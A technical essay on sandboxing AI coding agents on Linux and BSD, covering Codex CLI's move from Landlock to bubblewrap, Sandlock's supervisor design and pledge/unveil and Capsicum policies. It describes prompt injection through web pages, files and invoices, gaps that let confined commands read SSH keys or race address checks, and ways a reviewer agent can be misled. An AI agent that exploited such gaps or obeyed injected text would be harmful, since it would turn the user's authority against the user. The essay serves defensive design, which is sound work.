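SerenityOS, an operating system written from scratch, was the second system to adopt `pledge` and `unveil`, according to the January 2020 post *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS*. Like OpenBSD's developers, its developers maintain the kernel and the programs together, and they planned to use the calls in every program they ship. `cat` begins by pledging `stdio rpath`. `man`, which displays manual pages, unveils only the directory that holds them.

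Its developers also changed the promises to suit their own programs. Threads need a `thread` promise, whereas OpenBSD includes them in `stdio`. An `accept` promise lets a server that has opened its listening socket keep accepting connections after it gives up the right to create or connect other sockets. The developers avoided writing paths such as `/etc/resolv.conf` into the kernel because it seemed strange for a kernel to assume where files are. Six years later, OpenBSD moved partly in that direction with `__pledge_open`, though its kernel still holds the list of paths.

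## OpenAI's Codex CLI: from Landlock to bubblewrap

Codex CLI is OpenAI's command-line coding agent. On Linux it first used Landlock and seccomp to confine the commands it ran. In March 2026 OpenAI switched to bubblewrap, a launcher that gives each command a private view of the file system. Unlike Landlock, bubblewrap can keep a directory read-only inside a writable project, but it needs a kernel feature that some systems restrict.

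### What a coding agent does on a developer's machine

Suppose Ana asks Codex to fix a failing test. Codex sends her request and some of her code to a language model, which returns an edit or a command. Codex carries it out on Ana's laptop and sends back the output, and the model returns the next step. One request can lead to dozens of commands, including `git`, a package manager and the project's own tests. Unless something confines them, they all run with Ana's full authority.

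The model may choose a bad command, such as one that deletes the wrong folder. It may also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or a source file. This attack is called prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives it as a reason for caution with network access and web search. An agent that follows such instructions is like Hardy's compiler, because it uses Ana's authority on behalf of someone who has none.

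#### Why asking about each command is a poor safeguard

If an agent asks Ana to approve every command, she is unlikely to read the forty-first carefully after approving forty harmless ones. OpenAI's *Sandbox* calls this "approval fatigue".

Careful reading often wouldn't help either, because the text of a command rarely shows what it will do. `npm test` runs the test script in the project's `package.json`, which the agent may have just edited. That script can start other programs, whose names Ana doesn't see when she approves the command.

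Codex therefore has separate settings for what a command can do (the sandbox mode) and when Codex stops to ask (the approval policy). By default, commands can change files in the project without approval, and Codex asks Ana before it runs one that needs the network or has to write elsewhere, so she answers fewer questions, each about something unusual.

| Sandbox mode | What commands can do |
|---|---|
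| `read-only` | Read files |
| `workspace-write` (the usual default) | Read files; write in the project and temporary directories |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything Ana can do, including using the network |

Codex used to offer a stricter approval policy, `untrusted`, which ran only known-safe read-only commands without asking. OpenAI removed it in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). Users who want Codex to ask before every `git push` now write a rule for that command.

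Users can also have a second AI agent review the requests in their place. It looks for signs of data theft, attempts to find passwords and destructive actions. This further reduces interruptions, but an attacker who has misled the first agent could mislead the reviewer too. The reviewer also checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, so enforcement inside that boundary depends on the kernel.

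### The 2025 design: Landlock and seccomp

Codex confines commands by wrapping them, since nobody can rewrite every tool that a developer might use. The agent itself stays outside the sandbox because it needs the network to reach the model. OpenAI settled on this sequence in May 2025:

1. Codex starts a second copy of its own program under the name `codex-linux-sandbox`.
2. The copy checks the name it was given and, instead of acting as an agent, applies the seccomp filter and the Landlock ruleset to itself.
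3. It calls `execvp`, which replaces it with the command that the model chose.

The command and every program it starts inherit both restrictions. An earlier version of Codex created a new thread, confined only that thread and started the command from it. This worked because Landlock and seccomp can both apply to a single thread, but the macOS version ran commands through Apple's `sandbox-exec` launcher, and OpenAI found two approaches harder to maintain. The helper also avoids the danger of leaving another thread unrestricted, because it confines itself before it has more than one thread.

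#### Files

The ruleset in OpenAI's January 2026 code handles every file access right in Landlock's fifth ABI version. It allows reading and running files everywhere, and grants all the rights on `/dev/null` and a list of writable directories. In Ana's case, the list contains her project and the temporary directories.

Any command could therefore read her SSH key. It could not send the key over the network, but it could print the key, and Codex passes a command's output to the model. It could also copy the key into a project file that Ana later published. The code contained a note about adding read restrictions later.

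Codex applied Landlock on a best-effort basis, accepting a partial sandbox but stopping with an error if the kernel enforced none of the ruleset. Landlock can't restrict truncation on Linux 6.1, so a command there could still have emptied files outside the project. On any kernel, a command could also have made Ana's SSH key readable by other accounts with `chmod`, which neither Landlock nor Codex's filter blocked.

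#### The network

Codex used seccomp to shut off the network. The filter allowed a command to create only local Unix sockets, and made `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and `sendto` fail with `EPERM`. It left `recvfrom` available because tools such as `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code, use it to communicate with their own child processes. The filter covered both TCP and UDP, while Landlock at that time could restrict TCP ports but not UDP.

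The ban on `connect` also applied to local sockets, so it stopped commands from contacting `ssh-agent`, which Landlock could not yet do. But Codex installed the filter only when network access was off. If Ana turned on network access to let the agent download packages, commands could also contact her local services.

Seccomp cannot read the address that a program passes to `connect`, so the filter could only allow access to the whole internet or to none of it. It blocked `ptrace` but not signals, so a command could still have stopped Ana's editor.

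### Protecting `.git` inside a writable project

Willison (2025) called the isolation strong in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*. It mostly was for files outside the project, but the project also contains files that a command should not change, such as a git hook, which would later run outside the sandbox with Ana's full authority. A command that could edit the project settings in `.codex` might also loosen the restrictions on a later Codex session.

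OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the problem in a code change of 14 January, explaining that Landlock alone cannot prevent writes to `.git` when the surrounding project is writable. OpenAI gave no reason there. The likely reason, inferred from the kernel's documentation, is Landlock's additive rule, under which write permission on the project also covers everything below it.

The January change used bind mounts instead. A bind mount makes a directory appear at a chosen place in the file system, and the mount can be read-only even if the original directory is writable. Mounting normally requires root, so the helper first created a user namespace, which gave it the necessary privilege over its own private set of mounts. It then mounted `.git` and `.codex` read-only before enforcing the Landlock ruleset, because a process with Landlock file restrictions cannot mount anything.

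OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the guide to the helper program, included a short test of the sandbox. Writing to `.git/config`, `.git/hooks/pre-commit` or `.codex/config.toml` should fail, as should creating `.git/index.lock`, while writing an ordinary project file should succeed. Git creates `.git/index.lock` whenever somebody stages changes, so the agent cannot commit without leaving the sandbox, and Ana has to approve each commit.

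This version lasted just over a day. Codex could not start its sandbox on systems that do not let ordinary users create user namespaces. OpenAI first made Codex continue with Landlock alone on those systems, then removed the mounts entirely on 15 January without giving a reason.

### How bubblewrap confines a command

Three weeks later OpenAI added bubblewrap as an option. It said it wanted "a more uniform filesystem isolation model", the ability to make some directories read-only, and finer control over the network. Bubblewrap became the default on 11 March, and the change reached users in version 0.115.

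Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, is a separate open-source program. It creates new Linux namespaces, arranges the mounts that the caller asks for, and starts a command inside. For Ana's project, a simplified version of what Codex runs looks like this:

```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev \
      --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
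      --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
      --proc /proc \
      cargo test
```

The first line creates the user, process and network namespaces. `--ro-bind / /` makes the whole file system visible but read-only, and `--dev` supplies a minimal set of devices. Tools that need random numbers fail without these devices. `--bind` makes the project writable, and the second `--ro-bind` makes its `.git` directory read-only. Bubblewrap makes the mounts in this order, so later mounts override earlier ones at the same path. Codex then applies `no_new_privs` and a seccomp filter before the command starts.

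Codex sorts a user's rules so that the most specific path decides, as in OpenBSD's `unveil`. OpenAI illustrates this with a policy that makes `/code` writable, with exceptions inside it. The last column shows what the same rules would do in a single Landlock layer:

| Path | Rule | Under bubblewrap | Under Landlock's additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/code` | Write | Writable | Writable |
| `/code/.git` | Read | Read-only | Writable |
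| `/code/secrets` | None | Inaccessible | Writable |
| `/code/secrets/tmp` | Write | Writable | Writable |

To block access to a directory, Codex mounts an empty one over it. If the project has no `.codex` directory, Codex mounts `/dev/null` in its place so that a command cannot create one. Landlock cannot do this, because its rules apply only to existing files and directories.

Ana can now hide files by pattern, for example every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Codex searches for matching files before it starts a command and hides each one, so a matching file created while the command is running stays visible until the next command starts. If Ana limits the search depth to save time, Codex also misses files below that depth.

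The mounts close some of the gaps in the earlier design. `chmod` on Ana's SSH key fails because the key is on a read-only mount. The command also has its own set of process IDs, so it cannot signal her editor. But by default the command can still read the key, because the whole file system is visible.

Bubblewrap still does not amount to capability discipline. A command opens files by name, as before, and uses Ana's authority on whatever its private view contains. Capsicum closes the global namespace of file paths, whereas bubblewrap replaces it with a smaller one that unmodified programs can use. This is the main attraction for an agent that has to run whatever tools a project needs.

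#### Letting some network traffic through

With the network off, a command has a private network namespace without any connection to the outside, as well as the seccomp filter. Ana can also permit particular websites. Codex then sends traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of others:

1. Inside the sandbox, a helper process accepts the command's connections on a local address.
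2. It forwards them over a Unix socket to a second helper outside the sandbox.
3. The second helper forwards them to the proxy, which checks the requested host name against Ana's rules and either makes the connection or refuses it.

Once this bridge is running, the seccomp filter allows internet sockets but stops the command from creating any Unix socket. Because the filter now has to permit `connect`, a command that could create Unix sockets might reach `ssh-agent`.

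Landlock's port rules cannot distinguish between hosts, so this improves on what either Linux mechanism could do in 2025. The proxy resembles FreeBSD's Casper services and has the same weakness, so its list of permitted hosts has to be narrow. By default it refuses connections to addresses on Ana's own machine and her home network. OpenAI warns that the proxy cannot completely prevent an attacker from changing the address behind a permitted name between the check and the connection.

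The proxy is off by default. If Ana turns on network access without it, commands can connect to any host.

### The cost of depending on user namespaces

Landlock needs only a kernel that includes it and has it enabled. Bubblewrap as Codex uses it has to create a user namespace, and systems vary in whether they allow this. The change caused trouble on several of them:

- **Ubuntu.** Its AppArmor policy lets `/usr/bin/bwrap` create user namespaces. Codex came with its own copy of bubblewrap, which that permission did not cover, so the sandbox failed to start. Codex now prefers the system's copy.
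- **Older distributions.** Versions of bubblewrap before 0.9.0 lack an option that Codex relied on, and the developers had to add a way to do without it.
- **WSL1.** The first version of Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux cannot create the namespaces. Codex has not supported it since version 0.115.
- **Containers.** Docker and similar software may block the operations that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`.

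That last arrangement protects the rest of the computer, but a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

Where Ubuntu's policy still blocks the sandbox, OpenAI's documentation gives a command that turns off the restriction on user namespaces for every program on the machine. The restriction guards against the same kernel attacks as Landlock's rules for Linux namespaces, so Ana may have to relax a protection for her whole laptop to get a better sandbox for one agent. OpenAI first recommends installing Ubuntu's own bubblewrap package, which avoids that trade-off.

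### What became of Landlock in Codex

Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback that users have to select with the setting `use_legacy_landlock`. It accepts this setting only for policies that the old design can express, which excludes any policy with a read-only or hidden directory inside a writable one. Codex uses bubblewrap for such a policy when it chooses the sandbox automatically, and returns an error if the user has selected Landlock.

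When some users' copies of bubblewrap were too old, OpenAI decided against returning everyone to Landlock because that would have weakened the default sandbox and broken the proxy and the more detailed file policies.

OpenAI's documentation of mid-2026 lists bubblewrap and seccomp as the Linux default, and its guide to the helper described the same arrangement in April. In late August Vaughan still called the Linux sandbox Landlock plus seccomp. He was probably repeating an older description, an easy mistake because the command for testing the sandbox was still named `codex debug landlock` after the switch. OpenAI has also fixed faults in the sandbox since its first release. Some left gaps in its restrictions, and others broke legitimate commands.

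If Linux adopts Suess's proposed flag for exceptions, Landlock could protect `.git` without any mounts. That would remove OpenAI's original reason for switching to bubblewrap, but Landlock still couldn't restrict which hosts a command can contact.

### Other coding agents on Linux

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses bubblewrap on Linux and sends permitted traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

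Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, chose Landlock and seccomp. To hide files that a user has excluded, it adds an overlay file system, which places substitute copies over the originals. Like Codex, it needed something besides Landlock to make exceptions inside a project. Cursor reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two figures measure different things, and both come from companies describing their own products. They support the claim that people are asked fewer questions when a sandbox is used, but neither measures how often the sandbox stops a harmful command, which would be much harder to count.

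NVIDIA's OpenShell, an environment for running agents, puts each agent in a container and uses Landlock inside it to limit which paths the agent can access. Landlock's additive rule should be less of a problem there, because the container doesn't have to include Ana's home directory. Exceptions inside the project, such as a read-only `.git`, would still need another mechanism.

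## Sandlock: confining each command an agent runs

Sandlock is an open-source launcher for Linux that gives every command an AI agent runs its own sandbox. It uses Landlock and seccomp for rules it can set before the command starts, and a supervising process for decisions that depend on what the command does. By default it needs no mounts or user namespaces, the feature that caused trouble for Codex after the move to bubblewrap. In May, when the project was still very new, Wang and Zheng (2026) described the design in *Sandlock*. Ecosyste.ms (2026), a catalogue of open-source software, dates Sandlock's code repository to 13 March.

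### The threat model

Wang and Zheng assume that a command may run an attacker's code or read data that an attacker wrote. They trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent program that starts the commands. They leave out kernel flaws, attackers who already have root, attempts to exhaust kernel resources, and side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

On a developer's own computer, an agent may run `npm install` or a test suite dozens of times a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds per command is noticeable. Developers often cannot use root freely. Their agents need access to package registries and documentation sites, but must not send private files anywhere else.

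The language model also generates commands as it goes, so nobody can write an exact policy beforehand. For example, `npm install` needs network access and permission to write to the `node_modules` folder, while the tests that follow may need neither. A policy that covers both steps is too broad for the tests.

Prompt injection adds another problem, because the attacker supplies text instead of code. The danger is greatest when one process can read private data, communicate externally and see untrusted content, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta". One sandbox around the whole task cannot separate the three, since the task often needs them all. Wang and Zheng therefore want authors to split tasks into stages with different permissions.

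### What the kernel decides and what the supervisor decides

Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where something can decide it reliably:

| Rule | When the answer is known | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Directories the command may read or write | Before the start | Landlock |
| Signals and abstract Unix sockets | Before the start | Landlock |
| TCP ports, whatever the host | Before the start | Landlock |
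| Calls that no command should make, such as `mount` | Before the start | seccomp |
| Hosts the command may contact | At each connection | Supervisor |
| Web requests, by method, host and path | At each request | Supervisor and a local proxy |
| Arguments of a program about to start | At each `execve` | Supervisor |

If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

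In the paper, only operations that depend on run-time values reach the supervisor. In the source code of Sandlock 0.8.0, however, `openat`, `socket`, `close` and several other calls always go to the supervisor, partly to hide other processes from the command and to control the network information available to it. Landlock still decides which files the command may open, but every attempt also reaches the supervisor.

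The supervisor also enforces exceptions that Landlock cannot. If a policy allows a project but denies a folder inside it, version 0.8.0 intercepts the calls that open, run, link and rename files. Covering links and renames matters because they are easy ways to get around path rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing every denied path by renaming it, renaming its parent and linking to it.

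### From fork to start

Suppose Ana's agent wants to run `npm install`. Leaving out the cache and temporary directories that `npm` also needs, the policy might be:

```python
sandbox = Sandbox(
    fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/lib64", "/bin", "/etc",
                 "/home/ana/project"],
    fs_writable=["/home/ana/project"],
    net_allow=["registry.npmjs.org:443"],
)
sandbox.run(["npm", "install"])
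```

The list omits the rest of Ana's home directory, so the command cannot read her SSH key. Codex lets commands read widely by default because, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary workflows. Sandlock's users accept that drawback and have to list what each tool needs.

In version 0.8.0, the command then starts in this order:

1. Sandlock creates two pipes and forks. The parent will act as supervisor, and the child will become `npm`.
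2. The child asks the kernel to kill it if the parent exits, and checks that the parent is still alive.
3. The child sets `no_new_privs` and enforces the Landlock ruleset.
4. It installs the seccomp filter. In return the kernel gives it a notification descriptor, through which a supervisor can receive the calls that the filter holds back.
5. The child sends the number of this descriptor to the parent through one pipe and waits on the other. The parent attaches itself to the descriptor and signals that it is ready.
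6. The child closes every other descriptor except standard input, output and error and any that the caller chose to keep.
7. It calls `execvp` and becomes `npm`. The kernel closes the notification descriptor at this point, so `npm` cannot answer its own requests.

No code from the package registry runs until both restrictions are in place and the supervisor is listening. Step 6 deals with files that a process opened before confinement, which stay usable under all three systems described earlier.

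If a step fails, the child exits without running the command. Sandlock also refuses to start on a kernel below Landlock ABI version 6. By contrast, if the sandbox for an agent's job cannot start, GitLab by default runs the job without protection and logs a warning. Sandlock has since added settings that let a caller name individual protections to skip on older kernels, as documented in Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), from August.

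### Why the supervisor makes the call itself

Suppose one of the downloaded packages contains a malicious script, which calls `connect`. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor could read the requested address from the script's memory, compare it with the permitted ones and tell the kernel to continue. That would be unsafe:

1. The script's first thread calls `connect` with the address of the package registry.
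2. The supervisor reads the address and approves it.
3. A second thread overwrites the address in memory with the attacker's.
4. The kernel resumes the call, reads the address again and connects to the attacker.

This is the same race that keeps seccomp filters from following pointers. Sandlock avoids it by never resuming the original call. The supervisor uses the Linux call `pidfd_getfd` to get its own descriptor for the script's socket. It copies the address once, checks the copy, and passes that copy to `connect`, so later changes to the script's memory have no effect. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the script ends up with a connected socket.

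The supervisor also checks that each notification still belongs to a waiting call before using what it has read. Otherwise, if a process ID had been reused, it could act on data from the wrong process. Capsicum's process descriptors also address this hazard.

For network connections, the supervisor resembles one of FreeBSD's Casper helpers and, like them, would become a confused deputy if its checks were faulty.

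#### Host names and web requests

Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting addresses. An attacker who controls a permitted name therefore cannot redirect the command to a different machine later by changing the name's address. OpenAI warns that Codex's proxy cannot completely prevent such redirection. The drawback of Sandlock's approach is that a policy cannot use a wildcard to allow every host under a domain.

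One address can also serve many websites, so Sandlock redirects web traffic to a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request. The proxy can inspect encrypted HTTPS traffic only if the command trusts a certificate that Ana's sandbox supplies. Otherwise, only the rules on addresses and ports apply.

The paper's network rules cover only TCP, UDP and ICMP, and Landlock ABI version 6 cannot restrict Unix sockets with a path, so a command may still be able to reach `ssh-agent`.

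#### Starting a program

The supervisor cannot make an `execve` call on behalf of a command, because the call replaces the program in the process that makes it. The supervisor must let the original call continue, and the kernel then reads the arguments again. If the policy inspects those arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that shares the caller's memory. It refuses the call if it cannot freeze them all, for instance because a system setting forbids the debugging interface it uses.

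This lets a host program supply a function that examines each new program and tightens the policy. Ana's agent could cut off the network when `npm install` finishes and the tests begin. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a signal, because an attacker can rename `curl` or write a replacement, so security has to come from the restriction that the signal triggers.

The interface has become more restrictive since the first releases. In the documentation for Sandlock 0.7.0, from May, the function also received file paths, and an example used them to refuse access to a folder. This allows the race described above if the kernel rereads the path after approval. By August the function no longer received paths, and it could grant network access only within a limit fixed at the start.

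### Reviewing changes before keeping them

Sandlock can hold back a command's changes to the project. The supervisor redirects writes to a separate directory and makes reads show the combined result. When the command exits, Sandlock merges the changes, discards them or leaves them for inspection. A dry run lists the files a command would have added, changed or deleted, then discards the changes.

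This is another answer to the problem that led OpenAI to use bubblewrap. If a malicious script planted a git hook, the hook would appear in the list. But somebody has to read the list, and by default Sandlock merges the changes if the command succeeds. Sandlock also cannot take back anything the command has already sent over the network. Wang and Zheng suggest holding web requests in the proxy until the host program approves them, but had not built this.

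### Pipelines with different permissions

A Unix pipe sends the output of one program to the input of the next. Sandlock can give each program in a pipeline its own policy. This version of Wang and Zheng's example uses Ana's accounts:

```python
reader = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib", "/home/ana/accounts"])
worker = Sandbox(fs_readable=["/usr", "/lib"])

result = (reader.cmd(["cat", "/home/ana/accounts/2026.csv"])
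          | worker.cmd(["tr", "a-z", "A-Z"])).run()
```

`cat` may read the accounts and writes one file to the pipe. `tr`, which turns the text into capitals, receives that file's contents but cannot open anything in the accounts directory. An attacker who took over `tr` could not open the other years' accounts.

`tr` still has the 2026 figures in memory, so the split is useful only if `tr` cannot send them anywhere. In version 0.7.0, a policy that named no network destinations left the network open. By version 0.8.6, an empty list of permitted destinations blocked all outgoing traffic.

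The pipeline partly follows capability discipline. `tr` receives its data through a descriptor deliberately passed to it, as `sort` does in the ordinary shell command `sort < names.txt`, and it has no permission to fetch more. Wang and Zheng call Capsicum Sandlock's closest ancestor in spirit and describe a stage's permissions as its capabilities. But most of those permissions are lists of paths rather than handles, so `cat` opens its file by name and could open any other file in the accounts directory.

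Wang and Zheng name two limits. One is that Sandlock does not control what data passes through the pipe between stages. Suppose one stage extracts the text of suppliers' invoices and has no network access, and the next sends each supplier a receipt containing that text. A malicious invoice could hijack the first stage and make it put other suppliers' prices into the text for the attacker's receipt. The prices would then leave the computer even though each stage stayed within its permissions. Stopping this requires a defence that tracks where data came from.

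The other limit is that Sandlock enforces the split the author chooses and cannot check whether it is a good one. If someone gives the invoice reader network access because it sometimes downloads fonts, the split no longer prevents a hijacked reader from sending data out directly. Many tasks are also hard to split because a single step needs private data, untrusted content and the network together.

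### Measurements

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. They ran it on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Wang is the founder and chief executive of Multikernel Technologies, the company that makes Sandlock, according to the programme of a conference in Prague (Wang 2026). No independent test seems to have appeared, so the figures below come from people with an interest in the result.

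#### Starting a command

Running `/bin/echo` under Sandlock took a median of about 6 milliseconds over 20 runs, of which Sandlock added about 5. Most of the added time was spent building the Landlock ruleset and setting up the seccomp descriptor. Docker, which has to prepare an image and Linux namespaces, took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. An agent that ran 60 commands a minute would wait about 16 seconds of each minute for Docker to start them, and less than half a second for Sandlock.

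Wang and Zheng's comparison with Docker is fair on one point, since they measured the ordinary version that runs as root and described it as the more favourable baseline. But a per-command sandbox competes more directly with bubblewrap. They put bubblewrap and a similar tool at about 30 milliseconds without describing a test. A difference of that size would hardly matter to someone waiting several seconds for a model's reply.

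#### Network traffic

Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. They sent it 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients and took the median of five runs:

| Measure | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes (`SET`) per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads (`GET`) per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

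Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed throughput. But the Redis test is weak evidence about the supervisor, because Redis normally handles its connections with `read` and `write`, which Sandlock leaves to the kernel.

In a second test, two programs exchanged 256-byte messages, with the supervisor handling every send. The median round trip rose from 20 microseconds without a sandbox to 55 with Sandlock, and the slowest 1% of exchanges took at least 114 microseconds instead of 33. Docker's median was 19 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds is negligible for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. But a test suite that exchanged a million small messages with a local database through the supervisor would take about 35 seconds longer.

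#### Ten checks

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of the restrictions. Eight of them tried four operations with and without permission:

| Operation | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Denied | Allowed |
| Writing a file | Denied | Allowed |
| Connecting to a host | Refused | Allowed |
| Reading a private directory from a pipeline stage | Denied | Allowed |

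The other two checked resource limits. A command that tried to exceed its limit of four processes got an error, and Sandlock terminated one that tried to exceed 64 MB of memory.

All ten gave the expected result, so the basic rules work. None of them attacked the supervisor, for example by attempting the race on `connect`. The memory limit counts only the address space that a command requests through certain calls, so hostile code may get around it. Wang and Zheng recommend limiting such code with control groups, the kernel's own mechanism for rationing resources.

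Sandlock ran `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` unmodified after each tool was granted access to its temporary directories. The paper leaves a wider study of compatibility for later.

### Protection beyond the single command

The command shares a kernel with the rest of Ana's laptop, so a kernel flaw could defeat every restriction described so far. Sandlock reduces this risk by blocking some of the calls that such attacks use, including those that create Linux namespaces. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for running hostile code from several customers on one machine. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* goes further and recommends a separate kernel for coding agents wherever possible.

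NVIDIA's OpenShell, like Sandlock, uses Landlock for paths and seccomp to pass socket calls to a supervisor. According to *Airlock* (2026), it also puts the agent behind an outer barrier that blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor, so a socket call that slipped past the filter could still reach only the supervisor. Sandlock has no such barrier.

Nono, which uses Landlock on Linux, gives each tool call its own permissions, which expire when the call ends. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) explains that the tool receives a placeholder for each password or key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real password or key only into requests to an approved service. A hijacked tool therefore could not steal the key, though it could misuse the service during the call.

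Strands Box, which Amazon's cloud division released for Macs, keeps a history of what an agent has done, so a rule can block web requests after the agent has read a customer file, or allow `git push` only after the tests pass. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) quotes Marc Brooker, who described the design for Amazon, as warning that the tool has more code to trust and that bugs there "could mean bypassed policy". The same concern applies to Sandlock's supervisor, though Sandlock has only about 7,000 lines of Rust.

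Other tools confine the whole agent session. Hazmat, described in Help Net Security's *Hazmat* (2026), runs the agent under a separate user account, so the kernel treats Ana's keys as another user's files. Linux developer Jarkko Sakkinen recommends running a fine-grained sandbox, which protects the files in the home directory, inside a disposable container, which protects the rest of the system. Sandlock could serve as the inner sandbox.

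## One agent command under all three systems

Suppose Ana's agent has changed a small library and runs `make test`. `make` reads the project's `Makefile` and starts a shell for each step. One shell starts a C compiler, which reads header files from `/usr/include` and writes its output into the project. Another starts a Python interpreter, which loads the compiled library and runs the tests. The run needs the system's programs and libraries and the project directory, but not the network. This is hard to sandbox because nobody wrote these programs to run in a sandbox, and the agent may have just edited the `Makefile` that specifies which programs start.

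### The policy as sets

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained a language model to do file tasks by writing shell commands. They had to run every command the model produced, so they wrote down what a command may do as limits on sets. P is the command with all its descendants, W is the working directory and R is a fixed list of system paths:

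```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
net(P)    = ∅
wall(P)   ≤ T
```

The last line sets a time limit, which was ten seconds in their experiments. For Ana, W is `/home/ana/project` and R contains `/usr`, `/bin`, `/lib` and `/etc`. Her SSH key is in neither set. Compilers usually put temporary files in `/tmp`, which is outside W, so the launcher sets `TMPDIR` to a folder in the project.

Because P includes every descendant, a system that confines `make` but not the compiler it starts does not enforce the policy. None of the three systems limits running time, so the launcher has to kill a command that takes too long. Su and Wen's launcher kills the command's whole session, a group of related processes, but a hostile process could survive by starting a session of its own.

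Their sandbox also rejects commands whose text looks like a recursive deletion or a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stops responding. That check would cover only the words `make test`, so the kernel has to restrict what the command does when it runs.

### Capsicum with directory handles

On FreeBSD the launcher opens a directory descriptor for each part of the policy and limits its rights. Without error checks, and with only three of the directories, the code is:

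```c
#define RO CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK, CAP_FSTAT, CAP_LOOKUP, \
           CAP_MMAP_RX, CAP_FEXECVE
#define RW RO, CAP_WRITE, CAP_CREATE, CAP_FTRUNCATE, \
           CAP_MKDIRAT, CAP_UNLINKAT

int w    = open("/home/ana/project", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int usr  = open("/usr", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int lib  = open("/lib", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
int make = open("/usr/bin/make", O_EXEC);

cap_rights_init(&ro, RO);
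cap_rights_init(&rw, RW);
cap_rights_limit(usr, &ro);
cap_rights_limit(lib, &ro);
cap_rights_limit(w, &rw);
cap_enter();
fexecve(make, argv, envp);
```

The descriptors correspond almost directly to the policy. The process holds no socket and cannot connect one to an address, so the code needs no network rule.

Under Capsicum, the test suite never runs. `make` fails to start because the kernel looks for the run-time linker by path. The launcher can avoid this by starting the linker itself and passing it `make` and the library directories as descriptors. `make` then tries to open `Makefile` relative to the current directory and gets `ECAPMODE`. If a library such as `libpreopen` translated that call, `make` would next start `/bin/sh` by path with `execve` and wait for it with `wait4`, and capability mode refuses both calls.

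Developers could fix each of these problems in the source code. A build tool written for Capsicum would open `test_math.c` and `test_math.o`, start the compiler with `pdfork` and `fexecve`, and pass it descriptors for those two files and `/usr/include`. The compiler could then write only to `test_math.o`, a tighter limit than either of the other two systems offers here. But developers would have to change `make`, the shell, the compiler and Python, along with every Python package that opens its own data files. Attempts to avoid this work by translating paths have so far succeeded mainly with simple programs.

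### pledge with unveil

On OpenBSD the launcher lists the paths and then the kinds of operation:

```c
const char *p = "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock proc exec prot_exec";

unveil("/home/ana/project", "rwxc");
unveil("/usr", "rx");
unveil("/bin", "rx");
unveil("/etc", "r");
unveil("/dev/null", "rw");
pledge(p, p);
execl("/usr/bin/make", "make", "test", NULL);
```

The promises omit `inet`, `unix` and `dns`, so the command cannot open a network connection. The second argument to `pledge` sets `execpromises`. According to OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)*, a process can only reduce these promises, so they should apply to the compiler as well as `make`. The list needs `prot_exec` because the dynamic linker has to load library code into executable memory after the promises take effect.

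#### Whether the paths survive exec

According to the manual, a new program starts without unveiled paths, but this may not hold here. An OpenBSD slide on work planned for version 6.6 repeats the rule but calls the behaviour "still in flux". The description of `oki`, an OpenBSD launcher listed by Ecosyste.ms, instead says that the target program inherits unveiled paths automatically.

`oki` sets `execpromises`, which fits the idea that the kernel keeps the unveiled paths across `exec` only when `execpromises` is set. The read-only launcher `unveilro` is weaker evidence because it relies on `LD_PRELOAD` (Steele 2019), so its library can probably call `unveil` again inside each new program. Anyone writing a launcher should test this on the release they use by starting a program that tries to read a hidden file. If the list of paths does not survive `exec`, `rpath` lets the compiler read Ana's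 SSH key.

#### Programs that confine themselves

OpenBSD's own programs can be awkward to wrap because many call `pledge`, and the shell may exit if it asks for a promise, such as `tty`, that the launcher left out. Adding `error` to the promises avoids this, but forbidden calls then fail instead of killing the program. Theo de Raadt urged extreme caution when he introduced the option in December 2017, because "libraries and programs are full of unchecked system calls" (message reproduced by bsdb0y in *openbsd intro to update on pledge*). A launcher for unmodified programs therefore has to either let the test suite crash or use `error` and accept that the suite may continue in a bad state.

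Libraries cause less trouble than under Capsicum because `/usr` is visible, so Python can open its modules by path. The C library can still read its few system files through `__pledge_open`, but Python's own calls don't get this exception. If Ana installed Python packages in her home directory, importing them would fail as if they did not exist.

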